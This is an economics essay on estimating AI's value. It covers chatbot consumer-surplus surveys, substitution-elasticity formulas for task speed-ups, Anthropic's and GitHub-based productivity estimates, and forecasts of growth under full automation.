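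The AI survey asked about hypothetical choices, and nobody had to give anything up. Respondents do seem to have been paying attention, since none of them claimed to use a fictitious AI product that the researchers had included in the list. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab accepts that hypothetical answers may be biased, but argues that the bias is probably similar in each wave, which makes the estimated change over time more reliable than the estimated total. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't help determine whether the total is $172 billion or a third of that.

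### Being paid and paying

The result might also have been much lower if the researchers had asked what people would pay to keep their chatbots. In *How Much Would You Pay to Use Facebook?*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2018) asked some Facebook users how much they would pay for a month of access and others how much they would demand to give it up for a month. The median answers were $1 and $59. The means were $7.38 and $74.99, according to BloombergQuint, and 46% would pay nothing. Limited budgets can explain such a gap when people are asked about a serious risk of death, but hardly when the sums are ones most people could afford.

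One explanation for the gap is the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once you have it. In many experiments, however, this only doubles the amount, as Sunstein notes in the World Happiness Report (2026). Other respondents may be protesting against paying for something that has always been free, in which case their willingness to pay (WTP) is too low. *Valuing Facebook* (2019), a later national survey, found a very large gap for a range of social media and raised a third possibility. People may spend time on these services even though, on reflection, they do not consider that time worth any money, which would make the payment they demand too high.

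stevenc81 divides the AI estimate by seven, the average ratio in a review of many kinds of goods, and gets about $24 billion. Dividing by two would give $86 billion, and dividing by the 59 from Sunstein's medians would give $3 billion (own arithmetic). No ratio measured on other goods can settle the matter, and the Stanford study did not ask its respondents what they would pay. Its authors defend their choice on the grounds that users already have chatbots, so the right measure is what would compensate them for the loss. This is the right question if a government is considering taking chatbots away. It says less about how many people would have bought access if nobody had ever offered it for free.

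Subscription figures seem to offer a test with real money. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. OpenAI had 50 million paying subscribers that month. stevenc81 asks why 94% of users would decline to pay $20 a month for something worth $124.50 to them. One answer is that they can keep using the free version, so their refusal reflects the value they place on upgrading rather than on having a chatbot at all. The $124.50 is also a mean for Americans, and on the fitted curve more than half of users would give up chatbots for $20.

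### Comparing the surplus with revenue

The researchers conclude that most of the benefit goes to users rather than AI companies. Two of them first made this case in the Wall Street Journal. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their figures for 2024: $97 billion in consumer surplus and about $7 billion in American revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Both figures are for the United States in 2024, but the $97 billion seems to combine the July 2025 mean of $98 with about 82 million users in 2024 (own arithmetic). A small survey in December 2024 found a median of only $0.52, so users probably valued chatbots at less than $98 on average that year.

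The 2026 study uses a revenue figure of $14.2 billion, a forecast of worldwide spending in 2025, which the researchers treat as an upper limit for the United States. The fair comparison is with their $116 billion estimate of the surplus in July 2025, which gives a ratio of at least 8 to 1 if the forecast was accurate. The forecast is too old to compare with the $172 billion. According to *The Inference Bottleneck*, OpenAI's revenue had reached $25 billion a year by the end of February 2026, with about 66% of it from ChatGPT. That is about $16.5 billion a year worldwide from one product (own arithmetic).

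The card data allow a closer comparison for spring 2026. If 2.9% of the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 pay $20 to $30 a month, they spend $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion a year (own arithmetic). This rough estimate leaves out employer plans and the few expensive subscriptions, but the $16 billion calculated from the median would still be at least seven times as much. Egan and colleagues also expect consumers to keep a large share of the surplus, because competition limits what any one provider can charge. Their evidence comes from actual purchases, but the forecast depends on their model and on no provider becoming much better than the others.

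stevenc81 reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing a corrected surplus of $25 billion with American AI revenue of $80 billion to $100 billion a year. Most of that revenue comes from businesses, however, and the survey does not measure what those businesses gain. He also builds the American figure partly from companies' total revenue, which includes sales abroad. Revenue is in any case more than the companies gain, since they have to pay for chips, electricity and staff.

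### Harms to others and future systems

The survey counts only what users would lose. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write better scam messages adds to the total, but his victims' losses do not reduce it. Some users, such as a student whose classmates all have chatbots, might refuse to give theirs up yet prefer that nobody had one. Sunstein discusses such "product traps" in the World Happiness Report. The fitted curve assumes that everyone would need some payment to give up chatbots, so it cannot represent people who would be glad to be rid of them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also lists digital addiction, changes in people's expertise and the pace of scientific discovery among the effects it leaves out.

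The answers also don't put a value on future AI systems or on the risk of a catastrophe, since respondents were thinking about a month without the tools they already had. Users would keep those tools during a pause in training new models but would have to wait longer for improvements, so the $172 billion is not the yearly cost of a pause. The mean monthly value per user rose by $26.50 between July 2025 and March 2026, or about $37 billion a year for 115 million users (own arithmetic), and some of that increase may have come from people learning to make better use of chatbots they already had.

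## From faster tasks to more output

People who value their chatbots highly do not necessarily produce much more with them. To estimate the extra output, economists usually start from two numbers. The time share (*s*) is the fraction of working time that people spend on the tasks AI speeds up, and the speed-up (β) is the factor by which AI raises output per hour on those tasks. The usual shortcut combines them:

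gain in output ≈ *s* × (β − 1)

Someone who becomes 10% faster at tasks that fill half her day produces about 5% more. If she becomes five times as fast at tasks that fill a tenth of her day, the shortcut of multiplying the gain in speed by the share of her day gives 40%. The 5% estimate is close to the truth under most assumptions, but the 40% estimate could be more than four times too high or ten times too low, depending on how well the faster tasks can replace the others.

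### Hulten's theorem

The shortcut comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. The theorem applies to an economy that uses its resources efficiently (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*). If a producer whose sales equal 4% of GDP becomes 1% more productive, total output rises by 0.04%. For a single worker, the share of time spent on a task replaces the sales share.

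The theorem holds because someone who already divides her time well can't gain by moving a minute from one task to another, since the last minute spent on each is worth the same. If one task becomes slightly faster, she gains the time it saves her, and rearranging the rest of her day adds almost nothing. How well one task can replace another therefore doesn't matter for a small speed-up. After a large one, however, the best way to divide her day may be very different, and rearranging it can add more than the original saving.

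To illustrate the problem, Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of about 4% of American GDP, so by Hulten's theorem an equal fall in productivity would do equal damage in either. That is a good approximation for a small fall, but a large one would be much worse in electricity, because shoppers can go to another store and most firms can't work without power. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, the theorem gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Baqaee and Farhi get 0.61% when they allow for the rise in oil's share of spending.

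They also derive the next term of the approximation. When labour can move freely between uses, their result gives

ln(*y*′/*y*) ≈ *s* × ln β + ½ × *s* × (1 − *s*) × (ε − 1) × (ln β)²

Here *y* is output before the speed-up, *y*′ is output after it, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between the faster tasks and the others. Hulten's theorem gives only the first term. The second term is small if the speed-up is small (ln β is close to 0) or if AI affects nearly all tasks (1 − *s* is close to 0), and it is zero if ε is exactly 1. Otherwise, an analyst needs to know ε.

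### The substitution formula

Cunningham derives the gain from a speed-up of any size, assuming that ε is constant and that people divide their time to produce as much as possible. The derivation has four steps.

1. A worker spends a fraction *t*₁ of her day on ordinary tasks and *t*₂ on tasks that AI can speed up. Her output per hour is *A*₁ on the first and *A*₂ on the second, and α is the weight of ordinary tasks in her total output:

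   *y* = [α(*A*₁*t*₁)^((ε − 1)/ε) + (1 − α)(*A*₂*t*₂)^((ε − 1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε − 1))

2. She divides the day so that the last minute adds equally to output on either kind of task. This means that

   *t*₂ ÷ *t*₁ = ((1 − α) ÷ α)^ε × (*A*₂ ÷ *A*₁)^(ε − 1)

3. With this division of time, her output simplifies to

   *y* = [α^ε × *A*₁^(ε − 1) + (1 − α)^ε × *A*₂^(ε − 1)]^(1/(ε − 1))

The two terms in the bracket are in the same ratio as *t*₁ and *t*₂, so the first is a fraction 1 − *s* of their sum and the second is a fraction *s*.

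4. AI multiplies *A*₂ by β, which multiplies the second term by β^(ε − 1). The whole bracket therefore grows by a factor of (1 − *s*) + *s* × β^(ε − 1).

Applying the outer exponent gives the substitution formula:

*y*′/*y* = ((1 − *s*) + *s*·β^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

If the tasks are perfect complements (ε = 0), she has to do them in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/β). Suppose a piece of work takes 100 minutes and AI cuts one part from 10 minutes to 2. The work now takes 92 minutes, so she produces 100/92 as much, or 8.7% more. As ε approaches 1, the formula approaches β^*s*, and she divides her time as before. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, she drops the ordinary tasks and her output rises by a factor of β.

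Cunningham calculates the gain from a fivefold speed-up on tasks that took 10% of working time before AI. The last column is own arithmetic.

| Elasticity of substitution (ε) | Gain in output | Time share of these tasks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 8.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 35.7% |
| Perfect substitutes | 400% | 100% |

By contrast, a 10% speed-up on half of all working time raises output by 4.8% to 5.0% for any ε between 0 and 2. The gain moves away from 5% only when tasks are close to perfect substitutes, and it reaches at most 10%.

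Analysts use three versions of the shortcut, and each is exact for a different elasticity. The first, *s* × (β − 1), equals the formula's gain when ε = 2. The second, *s* × ln β, equals the logarithm of the gain when ε = 1. The third, *s* × (1 − 1/β), is the fraction of total time saved, from which the gain when ε = 0 can be calculated. An analyst who uses one of them for a large speed-up is therefore also assuming an elasticity, perhaps without noticing.

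The gain stays between 8.7% and 400% even if ε isn't constant. Cunningham is unsure of this, but it follows if doubling the time spent on every task doubles output. The worker can always keep her old mix of tasks and use the time she saves to do more of everything, which raises her output by 8.7%, so her best choice gains at least that much. Whatever she produces in a day with AI would have taken her at most five days without it, so her output can be at most five times what it was, a gain of 400%.

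### Before or after adoption

Researchers often learn how people spend their time only after those people have started using AI. If the sped-up tasks take 10% of working time *after* a fivefold speed-up, the order of the gains reverses. Output rises by 40% for perfect complements, 17.5% for ε = 1 and 8.7% for ε = 2. The tasks can't be perfect substitutes in this case, because people would then spend all their time on the faster ones.

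The reason is that complements which take 10% of the day at five times the speed must have taken much more of it before, so speeding them up was a big help. Substitutes that take 10% now took very little before, because people have moved towards them. In terms of the later share, *s*₁, the formula is

*y*′/*y* = ((1 − *s*₁) + *s*₁·β^(1 − ε))^(1/(1 − ε))

This is the original formula with 2 − ε in place of ε, so the results for ε = 0 and ε = 2 swap and the result for ε = 1 stays the same.

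The formula also shows how much better off Cunningham's household would be if the price of gold fell by 99% and the household then spent 1% of its income on gold (own arithmetic).

| Elasticity (ε) | Share of income spent on gold before | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

The household would be twice as rich only if it had been spending half its income on gold. If it had bought almost none, it would gain 1% or less.

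Cunningham gives an example from his own work with nearly the same numbers. He supposes he spends five minutes a day on literature reviews with ChatGPT that would otherwise take him eight hours, so he seems to get 16 hours of work done in an eight-hour day. If he had always spent five minutes a day on such reviews, ε would be 1 and his output would rise by about 5%. If he had hardly ever done them, it would rise by about 1% (own arithmetic).

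### Anthropic's estimate

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) applies Hulten's theorem to the whole American economy. Tamkin and McCrory had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken a professional without it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI saved 80% of that time.

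They matched the conversations to a standard list of the tasks in each occupation. For each task, they multiplied the logarithm of the speed-up by the share of working time that the occupation spends on it. Claude also estimated these shares, such as the 23% of their time that programmers spend writing and maintaining code. They then weighted each occupation by its share of American wages and added up the results, assuming no speed-up for tasks that did not appear in the data. If everyone adopts AI within ten years, as they assume, it would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, roughly doubling the recent rate.

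They add up logarithms weighted by time shares, which assumes that ε is 1 and that people keep dividing their time as before. Cunningham summarises the calculation as an 80% saving on a quarter of working time, or 20% of all time. This is close to the published total only by coincidence, because an 80% saving is a fivefold speed-up, and with logarithms a fivefold speed-up on a quarter of working time would raise output by about 50%. An increase of 1.8% a year for ten years implies a fivefold speed-up on about 11% of working time. With that share, output would grow by 0.9% a year if tasks were perfect complements and by 3.7% if ε were 2 (own arithmetic).

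The speed-ups are doubtful too. Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with the recorded times of 1,000 software tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.44, against 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. So Claude is almost as good as developers at ranking tasks by length, but a rank correlation doesn't test whether the 80% saving is right. The 80% figure also leaves out time people spend checking or correcting the work outside the chat. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, from 56% down to less than zero, though some of them tested older models.

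The largest speed-ups may also apply to work that nobody would have done without AI. For example, users took 11 minutes to develop a curriculum that Claude estimated would have taken four and a half hours. If a teacher would normally have reused last year's plan, she gets a better curriculum but doesn't save four hours. The calculation still applies speed-ups like this one to all the time teachers already spend on the task.

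The speed-up per task is also the main reason estimates differ. According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), it accounts for the entire gap between Anthropic's result and a lower one by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who took his speed-ups from controlled experiments.

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations. This time it multiplied the time savings by the share of tasks that Claude completed successfully, and it tried different elasticities of substitution between the tasks within each occupation. It did the same for its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software.

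| Assumption | Claude.ai (points a year) | API (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Elasticity of 0.5, allowing for failed tasks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

These elasticities differ from ε in the substitution formula because the exponent in Anthropic's footnote is the one that Baqaee and Farhi derive for labour that can't move between uses. With that exponent, an elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result as perfect complements when workers can move their time, and 1.5 gives the same result as an ε of about 1.3 (own arithmetic). The 0.9 is therefore the worst case if workers can move their time between tasks. Bottlenecks within a job could halve the gain but not remove it, although bottlenecks between occupations could reduce it further.

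With a million conversations, Anthropic had to decide whether to count rare tasks, and it chose the cut-off that reproduced its earlier figure of 1.8. The repeated result therefore does not independently confirm the first. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations would have given an estimate of about 5 points a year, so the choice of cut-off affects the estimate more than any elasticity in the table does.

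The mix of tasks is also changing, which a fixed set of weights would not reflect. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use had risen from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations in three months, and that the average hourly wage for the kinds of tasks people brought to Claude had fallen from $49.30 to $47.90.

### Code written and software released

Software is a good place to test whether faster tasks lead to more output, because developers leave records at every stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and for agents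 that write and edit code under the developer's supervision.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Fitted model for autocomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | (starting point) |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +54% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +30% |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | +11% | +65% | +19% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +13% |
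| Releases (versions published for users) | +10% | +20% | +9% |

Together, all the tools, including agents that work on their own, raise commits by 180% and releases by 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the researchers could not measure how much those agents contribute to releases. Without the agents, commits rise by about 145% (own arithmetic), still almost five times the increase in releases.

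Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make it look more effective than it is. To check for this, the researchers ran the same comparison for Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Even if busy periods explain all of that increase, it is far below the 109% for supervised agents. But it is about as large as the agents' effect on releases, which is also the least precise result. Releases rose by 29% for users of Claude Code and hardly at all for users of OpenAI's Codex.

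Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. At each stage, a developer has to combine the output of the previous stage with her own effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to publish. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation, using two parameters they fitted to the autocomplete data: an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the earlier output and human effort, and a weight of 0.75 on the earlier output. With these values, even an unlimited amount of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, barely more than the rise from trebling the code, as autocomplete did.

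The researchers' 0.25 can't simply replace ε in the substitution formula, because they assume developers put as much effort into each later stage as before. If developers can use the time they save on writing code to review it, more of the gain should reach the final product. The fit also requires the same two parameters at every stage, and the researchers call their own model highly stylised.

### Bottlenecks or low-value tasks

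Output would also rise less than task speed if AI mainly led people to take on "Cadillac tasks", which took too long to be worth doing before. Suppose a developer would like a chart of her team's bugs, but it would take ten hours to make and is worth only three hours of her time, so she never makes it. With AI, the chart takes one hour, so she makes it. A study of time savings would count nine hours saved, but she is better off by only two. If she had been going to make the chart anyway, she would have saved all nine.

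Cunningham suspects that this is the main reason large speed-ups have not produced equally large productivity gains. He finds that AI mostly speeds him up on fact checking, literature reviews and visualisations that he would otherwise have skipped. He therefore thinks the faster tasks mostly substitute for other work, whereas Demirer and colleagues see them as strong complements.

Both explanations fit the gap between code and releases, but they imply different uses of developers' time. If later stages are the bottleneck, developers should spend less time writing code and more time reviewing it. If AI makes low-value projects worth doing, developers should spend at least as much time as before on the tasks AI speeds up. Counts of commits and releases can't show which is happening.

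App stores provide some evidence for low-value projects. According to Demirer and colleagues, developers published 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with few downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

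Many of the extra apps may be worth little to anyone but their makers. But users have limited time to find and try new apps, and good ones may need more than three months to attract an audience. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart. Their data also don't cover software that companies write for their own use, where a tool with five users may be worth a lot.

### Measuring the elasticity

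The most direct way to measure ε is to observe how people divide their time before and after they adopt AI. The second step of the derivation shows that the ratio of time on the faster tasks to time on the others changes by a factor of β^(ε − 1). Suppose a fivefold speed-up raises the time share from 10% to 20%. The ratio rises from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so ε = 1 + ln 2.25 ÷ ln 5, or about 1.5, and output rises by 26%. If the share instead falls from 10% to 5%, ε is about 0.54 and output rises by 12% (own arithmetic).

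A simpler method, in the spirit of Baqaee and Farhi's calculation for oil, uses the average of the two shares as *s* in β^*s*. This gives 27% and 13% in the two examples, close to the exact answers, and doesn't require calculating ε. Either method can give a wrong answer if the time shares changed for some other reason, such as a new project or a new job.

Experiments could avoid that problem. Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or adding an artificial delay to an AI tool and recording which tasks they give up. Randomised trials that assign AI to some tasks and not others usually measure only speed. In a 2025 trial, software engineers chose their tasks before learning whether they could use AI on them. This design worked while most of them were not using AI anyway, but people who expect to have AI may choose different tasks from the start.

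Economists can also look for substitution in national statistics. In the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) set out a method for estimating the elasticity of substitution between AI capital (software, data and computing power) and labour. When AI capital becomes cheaper relative to wages, the elasticity is above 1 if the ratio of its income share to labour's rises, and below 1 if the ratio falls. In practice, a few AI companies dominate the data, and national accounts often treat cloud subscriptions as everyday expenses rather than capital. Firms also need time to reorganise before they can use AI well, so early data may understate how far they will eventually substitute it for labour. Bontadini and colleagues point out that even a perfect estimate would not determine the gain in output, which also depends on whether AI speeds up the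 tasks that hold production back.

For large speed-ups, a single elasticity may not be enough to calculate the total gain. Hulten's theorem holds for each small step of a large change, so the total gain depends on the time share at every speed along the way. In the example, tasks became five times faster and went from 10% to 20% of the day. If people moved to them as soon as they became slightly faster, the gain is 38%. If people moved only when the speed-up was almost fivefold, it is 17.5% (own arithmetic). A constant elasticity of 1.5 gives 26%. The shares before and after are the same in all three cases, so they are not enough to determine the gain.

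When the household starts buying matters for gold too. If it bought no gold until the price had fallen by 98%, then spent 1% of its income on gold, the last halving of the price would make the household only 0.7% better off (own arithmetic). Researchers could trace the whole demand curve for an AI tool by testing delays of different lengths.

The elasticity also depends on which activities are compared. Baqaee and Farhi report that industries tend to be complements while firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. Customers can easily switch to a more productive firm, but they still need food and electricity when software becomes much cheaper. An elasticity measured from how developers spend their day may therefore be far too high for the economy as a whole.

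## Valuing the automation of most work

If AI could do every job, one simple estimate of its value would be the total the world now pays its workers. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, used this figure to describe its market. According to Fortune, the company put total yearly pay at about $18 trillion in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide, and called the opportunity "absurdly large". The McKinsey Global Institute had earlier applied the same method to the work that existing technology could automate, which it estimated at about half of all paid activities and almost $15 trillion in wages.

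### What the wage bill assumes

Like the chatbot customer's monthly spending in the first section, the wage bill counts every hour of work at the value of the last hour. Using the wage bill to value AI that can do all jobs assumes that wages, prices and the mix of work stay the same while the supply of labour grows enormously.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of machines and buildings 40. AI then adds nine workers for every existing one, each as productive as a person. At the old wage, the extra labour would be worth 9 × 60 = 540. The table shows what would happen instead (own arithmetic).

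| Case | Output | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100% |
| Ten times the labour, same capital, elasticity of 1 | 398 | 40% |
| Ten times the labour, same capital, elasticity of 0.5 | 217 | 5% |
| Ten times the labour and ten times the capital | 1,000 | 100% |

The elasticity here is between capital and labour. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites estimates that mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so the third row is more realistic than the second. If the stock of machines and buildings stays the same, output rises by 117, about a fifth of the 540. If capital also grows tenfold, output rises by 900, but people first have to build that capital.

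The wage bill is also a poor forecast of what AI companies could earn. A company that controlled all AI labour could charge slightly less than a human wage and collect most of the $60 trillion, but its customers would save almost nothing. If many companies competed, the price would fall towards the cost of chips and electricity, and most of the benefit would go to buyers.

Computers already do some human work at a tiny fraction of the cost. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) notes that a person needs about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, while a smartphone can do 500 billion such calculations in that time. At a wage of $30 an hour, each multiplication would be worth 50 cents, and the phone would do $250 billion of work a minute. It would match a year of American GDP in about two hours (own arithmetic).

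### The price of nature

Economists had a similar argument about nature in the 1990s. *The Value of the World's Ecosystem Services and Natural Capital* (Costanza et al., 1997) collected estimates of the annual value of a hectare of wetland, forest or ocean, and multiplied them by the number of hectares of each on Earth. The total was $16 trillion to $54 trillion a year, with an average of $33 trillion, at a time when world economic output was about $18 trillion a year.

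The economist Michael Toman called the $33 trillion estimate for the world's ecosystems a serious underestimate of infinity, because nobody could live without any ecosystems. Bockstael and colleagues objected in 2000 that the figure could not be the world's willingness to pay, because people can't pay more than they have. It also could not be their willingness to accept, since no sum would compensate people for losing everything that keeps them alive. A price per hectare can help a government decide whether to drain one marsh, but it can't be scaled up to the planet.

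The wage bill has the same limits. If all human work stopped today, output would fall by nearly 100%, even though wages make up only 60% of output. The wage is a good guide to the effect of a small change, such as a 1% increase in the supply of labour, which would raise output by about 0.6%. Full automation would increase the supply by far more than 1%, so its value depends on how much the value of an extra hour of work falls as the supply grows.

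### When half of all tasks become unlimited

The substitution formula from the previous section can show what happens if AI becomes unlimited in speed at some tasks and does nothing for the rest. When ε is below 1, the term for the faster tasks shrinks to zero, and output can rise to at most

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(1/(1 − ε))

times its old level. If the faster tasks took half of all working time, output doubles with perfect complements and quadruples at ε = 0.5. At ε = 1 it grows with the square root of the speed-up and has no upper limit, and above 1 it grows faster still.

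Jones and Tonetti use a different limit. They write σ for the elasticity between tasks, and their formula for output after some tasks become infinitely productive is

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The results are lower because the people and machines that used to do the automated tasks don't move to other work. When half of all tasks are automated, output doesn't rise if tasks are perfect complements, and it only doubles if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. The table compares the two cases (own arithmetic).

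| Share of tasks with unlimited speed | ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.3, freed resources not reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ×2 | ×2.7 | ×4 | ×1.3 |
| 90% | ×10 | ×27 | ×100 | ×2.7 |
| 99% | ×100 | ×720 | ×10,000 | ×7.2 |

Raising the share of tasks automated from 50% to 99% matters much more than any difference between the elasticities in the first row. Each remaining weak link limits everything else, so removing the last few is worth more than removing the first half.

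Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3. They suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. They calculate a gain of only 18% (their formula gives 19%). But the displaced office workers would presumably do something else. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, with no extra capital, the gain would be about 48% (own arithmetic). The true figure is probably in between for some years, since an accountant would need time to become a good electrician.

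Their main evidence for weak links comes from computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing were a good substitute for other things, firms would have spent a growing share on it as it became cheaper.

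This supports an elasticity below 1 since 2000. But computing was also getting cheaper in the late 1990s, when its share rose, so a single elasticity doesn't fit the whole period. The elasticity for AI could also be higher if AI can do whole jobs that computers could only help with.

A small income share also doesn't show that a thing contributes little. In an example from Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, capital can provide up to 10 units of wellbeing and human labour at most 1. As capital becomes abundant, labour's share of income approaches 100%, because one more machine is worth almost nothing while one more hour of labour is still worth something. Yet labour provides at most an eleventh of all wellbeing. By the same reasoning, the 3% of income that computers earn is very weak evidence of what people would lose without them.

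### How weak links slow growth

In those examples, machines take over a fixed set of tasks all at once. To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti let either people or machines do each task, and firms switch to machines when these become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of switching, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises later because machines improve faster than people. A machine can therefore replace a worker while adding very little to output in its first year.

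Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each did. Had firms automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) up to 2023 would not have happened. These results rest on a weak measurement, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool what share of tasks firms had automated at various dates. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's figure, their minimum estimate of the machines' lead falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

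They then simulate the future. Firms spend part of their output on research, which makes machines better. Better machines lead to more automation, which raises output and leaves more for research. In one scenario, machines keep improving as they have across private business. In the other, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. These results are from the March 2026 draft.

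| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start of the simulation | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, if people can automate everything |

Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe a real economy. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth never explodes and eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the slow scenario, nobody could use growth over the next 75 years to tell these futures apart.

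The figures changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti's January draft put income 19% above trend by 2060, not 13%, and had machines improving at least 5 points faster than people. In Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13% in the fast scenario. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), dates that growth rate to 2040 but predicts at least 30% by then, mainly because the blogger expects automation sooner than Jones does. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links.

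### Why forecasts range from 0.07 to 30 points

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds anything from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to yearly growth over the next decade.

The lowest forecast here comes from Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He applies Hulten's theorem and multiplies four numbers: the share of tasks AI can help with (about 20%), the share of those tasks on which firms will find it worthwhile to use AI within ten years (23%), the resulting cut in labour costs on them (about 27%), and labour's share of all costs (a little over half). AI Frontiers gives the resulting productivity gain as 0.71% over the decade, and *AI Economics* puts it at 0.06 percentage points a year.

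He expects so little partly because he divides tasks into easy ones, where success is simple to check, and hard ones, such as treating a patient's cough or teaching teenagers. AI learns the easy tasks quickly, but he argues that it can only imitate an average person on the hard ones. The economist Anton Korinek sees difficulty as a continuous scale that AI will keep climbing as developers use more computing power and data, and growth reaches as high as 18% a year in his scenarios.

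Most other forecasts lie between these two. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 points a year. The OECD expects about half a point because regulation, liability and licensing slow adoption. Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points because it thinks investors will pay to overcome these obstacles.

Faster adoption explains much of the gap between Acemoglu's and Goldman Sachs's estimates, but it can't explain a growth rate of 18%. If AI helped with every task and every firm used it, Acemoglu's formula would still give growth of only about 15% over ten years, or 1.4% a year (own arithmetic). For growth to be higher than that, AI has to save much more than 27% of the labour cost of a task, or make the economy accumulate capital and ideas faster.

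In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI could plausibly speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did, though they do not think anyone should be highly confident of it. Historically, more people had more ideas, which raised output and allowed the population to grow further. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI can replace workers, an economy can again turn output into more workers by building more chips. Besiroglu co-founded the research institute Epoch AI and now leads Mechanize, so he is behind both this argument and the $60 trillion estimate.

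Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) links spending on computing power to automation. More computing power and better algorithms let AI do more tasks, which raises output, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Users can change the assumptions in an online version.

Full automation alone would not make growth explode. If machines do everything, the economy grows at the rate at which it adds machines:

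growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

With Jones and Tonetti's figures (20% of output invested, 0.4 units of output a year from each unit of capital, and 5% annual depreciation), growth is 3% a year. For growth to reach 30%, each unit of capital would have to produce more than four times as much as now, or 1.75 times as much if people invested half of all output (own arithmetic). Robots that can build more robots within a year or two might meet that condition, but buildings and power stations take longer to pay for themselves.

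Automated research matters because it can keep raising output per unit of capital. Both the explosive forecasts and Jones and Tonetti's include it, but Jones and Tonetti's growth is slower because people remain essential to some tasks for decades. Once machines can do everything, it no longer matters that tasks are complements. The main disagreement is therefore about when AI and robots will be able to do the last few per cent of the work, which cannot be determined by estimating ε from past data.

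### What the data show so far

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed tests of whether an economy is heading for explosive growth. If information technology is a good enough substitute for other inputs, its share of spending should rise as it gets cheaper, capital should take a growing share of income, and productivity growth should accelerate. He concluded from the data available then that a singularity was not near.

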